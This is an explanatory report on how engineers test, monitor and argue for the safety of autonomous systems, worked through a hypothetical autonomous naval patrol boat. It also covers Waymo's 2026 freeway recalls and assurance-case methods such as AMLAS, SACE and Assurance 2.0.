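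Testers would need about 1,100 real encounters to confirm a simulated miss rate of 3% to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. That is 11 times as many as the 99 in the shortest test of the boat itself. They would need fewer to compare things they can measure in every encounter, such as the contrast between hull and water or the time the boat takes to turn. A known target also helps testers check a simulation. Freeman, Kerr and colleagues' chapter on validating simulations in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023) shows an aluminum cylinder before it was buried 3 centimeters deep in underwater sediment, alongside a sonar image. A simulator of that sonar would have an exact object and depth to reproduce.

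*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* compared simulated and real traffic at one roundabout. The simulator produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometers and the real roundabout 1.21, a difference of about 3%. The researchers also found that the simulator reproduced the patterns of crash type and severity in police reports from 2016 to 2020. This is good evidence that the simulator represents human drivers at that roundabout, but weaker evidence that it represents them on other roads or around a car with nobody in it.

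The gap between simulation and reality can be much wider for images. Networks trained on the synthetic satellite pictures in SPEED+ did far worse on photographs of a physical model of the same satellite. A harbor simulator might therefore represent ferry traffic well but fog badly. An authority could then reasonably accredit it for testing the route planner but not the perception model.

Errors in a simulator can make a system look better or worse than it is. In the ACAS X study, simulated pilots sometimes climbed or dived suddenly toward another aircraft. Real pilots would do so less often, because the system alerts them to nearby traffic before it tells them to maneuver, and the simulator left those alerts out. But the simulator also assumed noiseless sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, and these assumptions probably hid other failures.

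Testers can correct the results of an imperfect but useful simulator with a smaller number of real trials. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) argues for combining evidence from models and tests of differing realism across a military program. Suppose the patrol boat misses 2% of craft in 100,000 simulated encounters. Testers repeat 200 of these on the water, where the boat misses the same four craft as in the simulator and three others. The three extra misses add 1.5 percentage points, which raises the estimated miss rate to 3.5%, over the limit. The correction has a typical error of about 0.9 points, and only more real trials would reduce it.

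### Live, virtual and constructive testing

Armed forces can also combine live, virtual and constructive elements in a single trial. Live elements are real people or machines in the field, virtual elements are people operating simulators, and constructive elements are forces that exist only in software. The Department of Defense recommends mixing the three when testing autonomous systems.

For the patrol boat, the live part might be the boat and two hired motorboats. A sailor in a simulator on shore could steer a virtual smuggler, and software could add 20 constructive ferries and dinghies. The boat's planner would receive the positions of the simulated craft as though they came from the perception model. Testers could then set up collision courses without risking lives. The sailor could also look for and exploit weaknesses, which scripted traffic can't do.

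The boat's cameras can't see a craft that exists only in software, so testers must either bypass the perception model or insert synthetic images, which then need their own validation. The planner will also misplace a virtual speedboat moving at 30 knots by almost 8 meters if its position arrives half a second late.

The Air Force has tested autonomous aircraft in stages of increasing realism. In July 2023 the Air Force Research Laboratory had AI software fly an XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, for three hours over a test range in Florida. According to the laboratory, the software had already gone through millions of hours of simulation and had flown the crewed X-62. The missile shots in 2026 combined live flight with simulation, as real combat drones fired real missiles at digital targets.

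### When the simulator finds no failure

Suppose the patrol boat completes 300 million random simulated encounters without a collision. Testers can conclude with 95% confidence that its collision rate in the simulator is at most one in 100 million. For the harbor, the limit is

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + δ

where δ is the most by which the simulator can misstate the probability of any event. If one real encounter in 10,000 involves something the simulator leaves out, such as salt drying on the lens, δ could be as large as one in 10,000. The first 30,000 runs would bring the simulated rate down to that level. The other 299.97 million could at most halve the limit on the real rate, because δ would stay the same.

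Part of δ comes from the assumed mix of conditions. In the ferry example, the estimate of one collision in a million was based on the assumption that ferries turn suddenly in one encounter in 1,000. If they do so in one in 200, the collision rate is five times as high. Extra runs under the old assumption would only make testers more confident in the wrong figure.

A simulated failure is easier to check than a simulated success. If an autonomous boat fails in simulation, testers can often stage the same encounter safely on the water, with a remotely controlled dinghy if necessary. If the boat fails there too, the fault is real, even if the simulator was crude.

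## Limiting, monitoring and updating a system in service

The patrol boat will probably enter service with faults that testers have missed, however long they search. Its designers can limit the harm these faults cause with runtime assurance, a design in which a simple, trusted monitor can overrule a complex controller and switch to a safe backup.

The US Air Force already protects pilots this way. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The recovery didn't depend on why the jet was diving, so the same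 design could protect an aircraft flown by a neural network.

### Controller, monitor and backup

The safeguard runs as a loop:

1. The untrusted controller issues a command, such as "hold this course at 20 knots".
2. The monitor predicts the state the vehicle will be in one time step later if it obeys.
3. If that state is in the safe set, a switch passes the command on unchanged. If not, the switch sends the backup controller's command instead.

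*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, the command that reaches the vehicle is

u_des if φ(x, u_des) is in C, and u_b otherwise

where x is the current state, u_des is the controller's command, φ predicts the next state, C is the safe set and u_b is the backup's command.

The safe set has to leave out many states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything, but no driver could stop it in time. The set can contain only states from which the backup can keep the vehicle safe from then on. A vehicle that starts in the set stays safe whatever the controller does, because each command either keeps it in the set or triggers the backup while the backup can still keep it safe.

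Suppose the patrol boat heads for a breakwater at 20 knots, or 10.3 meters a second, and its backup is to run the engines full astern, which slows it by 1 meter per second squared. It needs

v² / 2a = 10.3² / 2 ≈ 53 meters

to stop. The monitor checks once a second. When the boat is 70 meters away, another second at full speed would leave 59.7 meters, so the monitor allows it. One second later the same command would leave only 49.4 meters, so the switch starts the backup, and the boat stops about 7 meters short. A cruder monitor that only checked for a collision within the next second would wait until the boat was 8 meters away. The boat would then hit the breakwater at about 18 knots.

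This guarantee depends on the braking figure. If weed on the propellers cut the deceleration to 0.8, the boat would need 66 meters to stop and would hit the breakwater at about 6 knots, even though the monitor had worked as designed. Hobbs and colleagues note that a guarantee derived from a model fails when the real system deviates too far from the model. Engineers can allow for such deviations by calculating the safe set for the worst braking, current and sensor error they expect, which makes the set smaller.

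The proof doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so developers can retrain the controller without repeating the proof. They also don't have to prove anything about a large network, because the monitor and backup can be small programs. However, Hobbs and colleagues present runtime assurance as a way to add confidence, and they still expect engineers to have some confidence in the main controller.

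### ASTM F3269 and the X-62A

ASTM International, a standards body, published a standard practice for this design, F3269, in 2017. It covered uncrewed aircraft at first, and the 2021 edition extended it to aircraft in general. The standard calls the untrusted part the complex function and surrounds it with an input manager that handles the sensor data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions. Developers build the surrounding parts to the assurance level the hazard requires, but they can build the complex function to a lower one. This could help learned systems considerably, because the August 2025 draft guidelines for machine learning in aviation went no higher than level C.

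The best-known flights of learned controllers under similar protection are those of the X-62A, a modified F-16 that experimental software can fly. Its safety system disconnects the software if the aircraft exceeds preset limits, and a safety pilot on board can disconnect it at any time. Between December 2022 and September 2023, teams in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program made 21 flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles an hour. DARPA reported that the safety pilots never had to switch the software off during the dogfights.

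The program is good evidence that a team can change learned software quickly and still fly it safely with a pilot on board, but it is weak evidence of the software's reliability. Even 21 flights without a dangerous failure would show only, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 13% of such flights have one.

### Where runtime assurance breaks down

A monitor can act only on the data it receives. If the patrol boat's monitor gets its list of nearby craft from the perception model and the model misses a canoe, the monitor will predict a clear path and approve a course that hits the canoe. The F-16's system avoids this problem by comparing the jet's position with a stored map of the terrain, which doesn't depend on what the pilot sees, but no such map exists for canoes. The boat's monitor could have its own radar, but radar and cameras may both miss a low wooden canoe in rough seas.

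Vehicles that cannot stop safely have no simple backup. An airplane's backup might have to fly to a runway and land, which is much harder to verify than a ship's backup that puts the engines full astern. A car can brake, but stopping in a freeway lane risks a collision from behind.

A cautious monitor can also keep the boat from doing its job. At 5 knots the boat can stop within about 4 meters, even with weed on its propellers, so the monitor would let it pass moored yachts but not chase an intruder through them at 20 knots. The boat might also repeatedly slow down under the backup, return to its normal controller, speed up, and trigger the backup again. Engineers can reduce this by returning control only after the boat has gained a clear safety margin. They can also use a filter that changes the command as little as safety allows, for example by turning the boat five degrees instead of stopping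 it.

These measures protect the vehicle but not its mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work focused mainly on avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It proposes also checking whether a command would leave the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints within its remaining budget. A series of safe detours around ferries, for example, could use up the fuel the patrol boat needs to finish its patrol.

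This kind of safeguard also cannot enforce the 3% limit on missed craft. The boat's position and speed are enough to detect that it is about to hit a breakwater, but not that its model has just missed a kayak.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another kind of monitor estimates how much each input differs from the training data. If the difference is large, the boat can call for a person or switch to its backup. One common design uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. It usually rebuilds images less accurately when they differ from those it trained on, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar input.

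In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) tested this for the US Navy, which hopes to use cameras to track aircraft on carrier decks. As a simple substitute, they used small images of rotated handwritten digits. An autoencoder trained on digits rotated by 0 to 10 degrees rebuilt digits less accurately the further they were rotated. A separate classifier, trained on the same range, got 100% of digits right at 10 to 20 degrees but 22% at 90 to 120 degrees.

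So an unfamiliar input doesn't always produce a wrong answer. A detector with a cutoff of 10 degrees would have flagged many images that the classifier read perfectly. Goodman and colleagues found that rebuilding error rose with unfamiliarity, but they didn't report how often a detector with a fixed threshold would miss an unfamiliar image or raise a false alarm.

Other researchers have measured those rates on ordinary photographs. They usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then measure the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), Liang, Li and Srikant reduced that share from 34.7% to 4.3% in one comparison. However, they tuned the method on a sample of the unfamiliar images, and a navy won't have a sample of the unexpected things its boat encounters.

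Even the better figure would be hard for a crew to work with on patrol. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 images from the boat are unfamiliar. The detector catches about 96 of them but also flags 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, giving 495 false alarms. Only about one alarm in six is real, and at one image a second the crew would get nearly 180 false alarms an hour. Requiring several flagged images in a row would help, though less than it would if the images were independent.

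Detection is also harder when the difference is small, as with a canoe of an unfamiliar shape on an ordinary sea. This type of monitor is better suited to detecting fog, a dirty lens or a failing camera, which change most of the image.

### Watching for drift

The mix of inputs can also change gradually, which engineers call drift. Each image may look normal on its own, so a drift monitor compares groups of images, or records about them, with the data from the original tests.

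The patrol boat's model misses 2% of craft by day and 8% at night, and its tests assumed that 10% of traffic comes at night. In a month with 400 craft, the navy should therefore see about 40 at night. If it sees 60, chance is unlikely to be the explanation, because a count that high would occur in only about one month in 1,000 if the night share were still 10%. Sixty craft is a night share of 15%, which raises the expected miss rate from 2.6% to 2.9% and still meets the limit. The expected miss rate exceeds the limit once the night share passes about 17%, so the navy can set its alarm below that level.

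This method can miss changes, because the records include only the craft that the boat detected. If kayaks become popular but the model doesn't detect them, the counts won't change. The right response to an input can also change. For example, smugglers may start using ordinary fishing boats, which would look the same in images as before but require a different response.

To catch such changes, the navy needs the true answers for a sample of encounters. It could send 100 hired craft past the boat each month and raise an alarm if there were seven or more misses. If the true miss rate were 3%, this would give a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the rate had doubled to 6%, each monthly check would have only a 39% chance of catching it, so the navy would take two and a half months on average to find out. Larger samples would shorten the delay but cost more.

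### What an update does to earlier evidence

Once a monitor reveals a weakness, developers will usually want to retrain the model. The new version then needs much of its evidence again:

| Evidence | After retraining the boat's perception model |
|---|---|
| Labeled test data | Still usable, unless developers have tuned the model on it |
| The 99 trials and the results for each slice | Repeat |
| Alarm threshold set by conformal prediction | Recalculate from the new model's scores |
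| Proofs about the network | Repeat |
| Proof that the monitor and backup avoid the breakwater | Stands if the monitor doesn't rely on the model and the boat brakes as before |
| Accreditation of the simulator | Usually stands, but searches for failures need repeating |

Developers normally begin with regression tests, which rerun old cases to check that nothing has become worse. An improved total can hide new failures. Suppose the old model missed 30 of 1,000 test craft and the new one misses 25. The new model may have detected 20 of those 30 and begun to miss 15 others. If the set contains 60 sailing dinghies, and 12 of the 15 newly missed craft are dinghies but none of the 20 newly detected craft are, the miss rate for dinghies has risen by 20 percentage points. Testers should therefore compare the two models' results on each craft.

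Regression tests also cover only situations that someone has already recorded. Developers often add each newly discovered failure to the set, which lets them check whether they have fixed that case but gives little evidence about similar ones.

Running the new model in shadow mode can reveal more. The boat's computer gives both versions the same live images, but only the old version affects the boat. People then examine the images on which the two disagree. This is an easy way to find differences between the versions in real traffic, though it can't reveal craft that both miss. It also doesn't show how the boat would behave with the new model in control, because the boat would then follow different courses and the model would receive different images.

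### Learning in service

Some systems keep learning after delivery. The Department of Defense lists this dynamic learning as a particular challenge for testers, and the methods it recommends include continuous testing and further tests after acceptance. A test result applies only to the version tested. The patrol boat's 99 trials, at half an hour each, take just over two days without a break, so if the model updated itself every night, testers could never finish the trials on a single version.

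The boat also has no labels for the images it collects at sea, so its model would have to train on its own predictions. If the model confidently classifies kayaks as driftwood, it will add those images to its training data as driftwood and become more confident in the error. Retraining on new data can also make a network lose earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

In Goodman and colleagues' framework, each network has a reserved set of parameters and an active set that keeps learning. The software replaces the reserved set only if the active one meets the safety and performance standards and the reserved one either fails them or performs worse. Operators can also require a person to approve the replacement. The framework uses a stored test set to check for forgetting, and a monitor can notify users, start retraining or shut the system down.

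Retraining kept the classifier useful well beyond its original range when the digits rotated slowly, but it made little difference to accuracy when they rotated quickly. Although the experiment used toy images, the same limit probably applies at sea. A network can't adapt to a new condition until it has collected examples of it, and by then a smuggler may have stopped using a new tactic.

It is safer to collect data while the patrol boat is in service, retrain the system on shore and, after testing, release a version that stays fixed until the next release. The navy then always knows which version its evidence applies to.

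### Waymo's freeway pause and recalls

Waymo updates its driverless taxis through fixed releases of this kind, and its record in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether an update has worked. The company's mileage on city streets is strong evidence that its cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers there. Freeways are a newer part of its operating domain, and it began offering passengers trips on them in California in November 2025 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

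In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognized and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo told NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

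Waymo recalled 3,871 cars for a software update. The new software was better at recognizing construction zones, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on June 16, started to return to freeways on June 25, and had updated every driverless car by June 29.

Waymo cars continued to enter closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between October 1 and November 6, including on November 5, when three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that another car tried the next day to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic in San Francisco.

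On November 6 Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, to keep them away from closed lanes. Three more cars entered a coned-off work area on November 9, according to *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an account of the recall filings in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

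Waymo's cars entered construction zones 13 times in April and May and entered closed lanes 11 times in the autumn, so the June update didn't solve the problem. To judge whether it reduced the rate of entries, an outsider would also need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly in each period. For Waymo to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, they would have to pass about 3,000 in a row without entering one, and the count would restart whenever Waymo changed the relevant software.

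The case also shows the limits of a safeguard that depends on perception, since a car that doesn't recognize a row of cones as a closure won't slow down for it. Keeping the cars off freeways altogether is much more dependable because the software needs only a map, but it greatly reduces service. As of November 30, Waymo had no final remedy to replace the restriction.

Waymo filed two recalls on November 19, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerns the closed lanes, and the other follows a crash in May at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. The software recognized the officer's signal and stopped the car, but it didn't keep the command in force after passing vehicles hid the officer. Once the way ahead looked clear, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. A test that scored single images would have missed this fault. Waymo finished the update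 for this fault on November 6, before it filed the recall.

An earlier update is also in doubt. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 because some that had stopped for a school bus set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that every affected car had already received the updated software. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, is examining further school-bus incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026. In November NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had failed, and most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo had installed it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

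Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes like these make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles, though this matters less for the crash rate on city streets, which covers many releases.

California will lift its freeway restriction on Waymo only when the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo is gathering evidence on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can take over if a car drives toward traffic cones.

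## How an assurance case joins the evidence into one argument

By the time the patrol boat is ready for service, the navy may have a validated dataset, 99 trials, a few proofs, millions of simulated encounters and a monitoring plan. None of these shows by itself that the boat is fit to patrol the harbor. Engineers connect them in an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptable for a given use in a given environment. If the argument covers only safety, they usually call it a safety case.

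The approach grew out of British rules on workplace safety. In the 1970s, a government committee found that detailed regulations encouraged companies to comply without thinking, and that many rules were out of date by the time they took effect (Graydon and Holloway, 2016, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*). Britain began to require operators to assess their own risks and explain why their precautions were adequate. The practice spread to offshore oil, railways and defense. UL 4600, a standard for automated vehicles, also calls for a safety case.

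### A short case for the patrol boat

Engineers build an assurance case by dividing a top claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly. They also state the reasoning behind each division, the conditions under which the claims apply, and the assumptions the claims rest on. Many draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols.

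The patrol boat's top claim might be that, by day and night and in waves up to a stated height, at most 5% of intruders get into the harbor unchallenged and the risk of collision is acceptable. Four sub-claims could support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The perception model misses at most 3% of small craft | 99 trials without a miss | The craft in the trials resemble those in service (weakest link) |
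| Everything else that can go wrong lets in at most 2% of intruders | Trials of the whole boat; failure records for the engines and rudder | Engineers have thought of every other cause |
| The boat avoids fixed objects | Proof about the monitor and backup; braking trials | The chart is right, and the boat always brakes as hard as the proof requires |
| The boat avoids other vessels | Simulated and real encounters | The perception model reports the vessels |

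The first two sub-claims are linked to the 5% limit by simple addition. This reasoning holds even if the two kinds of failure tend to happen together, because the share of intruders affected by at least one of them can't exceed the sum of the two shares. But it fails if neither sub-claim covers some cause of failure, such as two intruders arriving at once when the boat can challenge only one.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the trial craft resemble the traffic. Testers can compare them with harbor records, but those mostly list craft that somebody noticed, and smugglers can change how they travel. The assumption also affects the fourth sub-claim, because a model that can't detect canoes will both let them in and run into them. A reader of four separate test reports could easily miss this connection. Repeating the same trials wouldn't help, so the navy should either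 pay for trials with canoes on foggy nights or limit the top claim to ordinary traffic.

### Hazards when nothing is broken

The claims about collisions depend on how completely engineers have listed the ways a collision could happen. Engineers often make this list by asking which parts might fail. With System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT and colleagues, they instead look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, even if every part works.

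Analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information each controller receives. Next, they consider how each command could be unsafe. The patrol boat's backup controller, for example, can order the engines full astern, and this could lead to an accident in four ways:

- The backup doesn't give the order, and the boat hits the breakwater.
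- It gives the order while a ferry is close behind, and the ferry hits the boat.
- It gives the order too late for the boat to stop.
- It ends the order too soon, while the boat is still moving forward, or too late, after the boat has started moving backward toward a moored yacht.

Finally, the analysts look for reasons why a controller might do each of these things. In the ferry example, the monitor correctly predicts that the boat will hit the breakwater and the engines respond correctly, but the designers didn't give the monitor any information about what was behind the boat. The proof that the boat stops before the breakwater is still correct, but it doesn't cover this accident. Engineers could add a rear-facing radar, or require the boat to slow down earlier when another vessel is following it.

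Waymo's recall over a police officer's hand signals also involved a command that ended too soon.

STPA produces requirements rather than probabilities, so it can't show that the boat meets its 3% limit. The analysts can also miss a hazard if their diagram omits a controller, such as the harbormaster who directs the ferries by radio.

### AMLAS, a method for machine-learning components

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to build the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains its six stages using a detector for stop signs on British roads. At the end of each stage, engineers fill in a template for one part of the argument.

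1. Scoping: Engineers decide what the component must do to keep the vehicle safe, whatever technology it uses. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of video frames when one is within 80 meters, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 meters of its true position.
2. Requirements: They translate these needs into measures that suit a trained model. The example uses mean average precision, a single score that reflects missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes. It must be at least 0.90 throughout stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.
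3. Data: They specify how relevant, accurate, balanced and complete the data must be, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification. The example's images come from Germany, so the developers remove signs that Britain doesn't use. They also add synthetic images of heavy rain.
4. Learning: Developers train many models, choose the one with the best balance between missed and false signs, and record the reasons for their decisions in a log.
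5. Verification: The chosen model faces data that the developers have never seen, including deliberately hard cases such as partly hidden signs in fog. Engineers add mathematical proofs where the network is small enough.
6. Deployment: Engineers install the model on the vehicle's own computer and repeat the tests, because a smaller computer may store the parameters less precisely. They also plan how to monitor the model in service.

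The second stage is easy to get wrong, even in this example. A detector that raised no false alarms but missed 10% of signs could score 0.90, although the first stage allows it to miss only 5%. Paterson and colleagues say developers must show that their threshold meets all three of the original requirements. Here it would be simpler to set a separate limit on missed signs.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) says that developers must not see the verification data, because they can always train a model to handle a particular difficult image without fixing the general weakness. But because testers choose these images to be difficult, the error rate on them doesn't estimate the rate in service. The patrol boat would still need its 99 trials with randomly chosen craft.

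Engineers have applied AMLAS to software that recommends treatment for sepsis, a wildfire alert system and an emergency brake for cars. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) counts 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces for the brake. The assurance case for a tool that diagnoses prostate cancer had to change after deployment. The tool could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. Its designers hadn't foreseen this hazard, so they went back to the hazard analysis.

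These projects show that engineers in different fields can use AMLAS, but not that it makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well it works. The method mainly covers supervised learning and depends on other engineers to identify the hazards of the whole system correctly.

### SACE, a method for whole systems

York's companion method, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), divides that earlier work into eight stages. Engineers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, and write a "safe operating concept", which sets out how the system must behave to control those hazards. They then derive safety requirements for each level of the design, justify the design against them, and look for new hazards that the design itself creates. The seventh stage covers operation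 outside the intended context, and the eighth covers verification.

As in STPA, a hazardous scenario in SACE includes a decision, which may be dangerous even when nothing has failed. For example, a ferry might cross ahead of the patrol boat in fog, and the boat might decide to hold its speed.

The level of detail in the operating context matters too. An office robot's designers might list doors among the things it will encounter without mentioning glass doors, which lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) may not detect.

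The seventh stage would expose a gap in the patrol boat's short case, which doesn't cover what happens when the fog becomes thicker than the stated limit. Engineers would need to add claims that the boat recognizes such fog and that it can then reach a safe place or hand over control to a person. They would need evidence for each claim, including evidence that the boat is safe during the handover.

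SACE covers one system at a time and only the work done before that system enters service. It also leaves the definition of "sufficiently safe" to others. York's researchers point out that people may accept a different level of risk from an autonomous system than from an equivalent human-operated one, so the human accident rate may not be the right standard.

### The Pentagon framework of 2025

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader case for military AI. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues work at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, the research organization MITRE and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. Their top claim is that a system used within its defined scope will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. This claim covers effectiveness as well as safety, so a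 patrol boat that never hit anything but let every smuggler through would not satisfy it.

The framework has three phases. To prepare for assurance, a program describes the mission and the system, writes its claims, and agrees on what evidence it needs and who will review it. To establish assurance, it repeatedly assesses the system, fixes problems, checks the fixes, and adds to the case until the agreed reviewers accept the top claim. To maintain assurance, it monitors the system in service, controls which software version each unit runs, investigates incidents, and reassesses the system at regular intervals and after major changes. For example, if the navy retrained the boat's perception model, it would have to reassess the boat and update the case.

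The main addition is to put safety, security, legal compliance and performance in the same argument. The Pentagon normally assigns these to separate offices, each with its own tests and vocabulary. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that passes two reviews. Security testers look for familiar software weaknesses, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable. Neither group checks whether someone could make the robot move dangerously by placing a pattern in front of its camera.

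The patrol boat has a similar problem if a smuggler can hide a hull from the model by painting a pattern on it. This security weakness also raises the miss rate and could cause a collision. If the pattern instead makes the model mistake a fishing boat for an intruder, the mistake may have legal consequences. In a joint case, the same doubt appears under every claim it affects. A joint case can also save work, because one set of trials can support several claims without being repeated for each office.

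The framework sets no acceptable level of risk, and each program chooses its own test methods. Kapusta and colleagues describe the steps only in outline, report no trial of the framework on a real system, and say that programs will need more detail to use it. They also define a system as "assured" once the relevant people are confident enough in the top claim and have accepted the case for it, so a system could count as assured even if the argument for it is bad.

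### The Nimrod review and confirmation bias

In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) reports that Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that it was full of errors, missed the main dangers and had become a paperwork exercise. According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, the review also blamed the use of such cases for a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety.

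Leveson considers this a general risk. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Chris Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a case free of this bias.

The bias may also spread to the people who review the case. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarized Leveson's argument that regulators start to think like the applicant when they should act as opponents. Peter Ladkin replied by asking why, if the bias is such a problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it. Some companies submit the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and a contributor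 to another discussion on the list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, had seen no systematic bias among safety-case assessors. This is one person's experience, but it suggests the problem isn't unique to safety cases.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who helped to write AMLAS and SACE, reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write them only after development is over. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

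The Nimrod disaster is strong evidence that an organization can produce a worthless safety case and believe it. But the aircraft might have been no safer without one, because the same organization could have filled in a checklist just as badly.

### Why confidence doesn't add up

Another objection is that nobody can reliably calculate confidence in the top claim from confidence in its parts. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of 20 sub-claims, all of which must be true. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If all the doubts come from one shared assumption, it could be as high as 95%. If at most one sub-claim can be false at a time, it could be zero. The 20 separate figures don't show which of these applies, and in the patrol boat's case at least two sub-claims share an assumption.

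Researchers have proposed many ways to do the calculation. Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA, examined 12 and found that nine could give implausible results. In one example, a system had 21 hazards with good evidence for each, and the safety claim scored 0.80. When they replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that strongly suggested a problem, the score fell only to 0.77, which was still acceptable under the method. When they described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08.

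A second method gave 90% confidence that a system was safe when an assessor was 99.9% sure that the list of hazards was complete, and still gave 86% when the assessor was only 0.1% sure.

These examples show that the existing methods weren't ready to support decisions about whether to put a system into service, but they don't rule out a method that could. Researchers are still proposing new ones; *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), for instance, describes one that revises the figures while a system is operating.

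Unaided judgment has problems too. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which 31 master's students rated steps in an argument on a five-point scale. When the students rated the same step again, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 point.

For the patrol boat, the navy can reasonably quote 95% confidence in the 3% miss rate, because that figure comes from a defined test. The navy shouldn't combine the 95% with somebody's feeling about whether the trial craft were typical and present the result as one number.

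### Searching for reasons the argument is wrong

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, responds to both objections. It asks people writing a case to search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could be wrong. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby also argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a case.

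*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. If the patrol boat missed eight of 100 hired craft last month, that would count against the claim that it misses at most 3%. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, though the claim may still be true. If all the craft in the original 99 trials were motorboats, the trials would provide little evidence of how often the patrol boat misses canoes.

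*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that a case is incomplete until its writers have dealt with every defeater. They can answer a defeater with new evidence, such as trials with canoes, or change the system or the claim. They can also record it as a residual doubt, which the people who approve the system must knowingly accept. To counter confirmation bias, a second team can write a counter-case, arguing as strongly as it can that the boat is unsafe.

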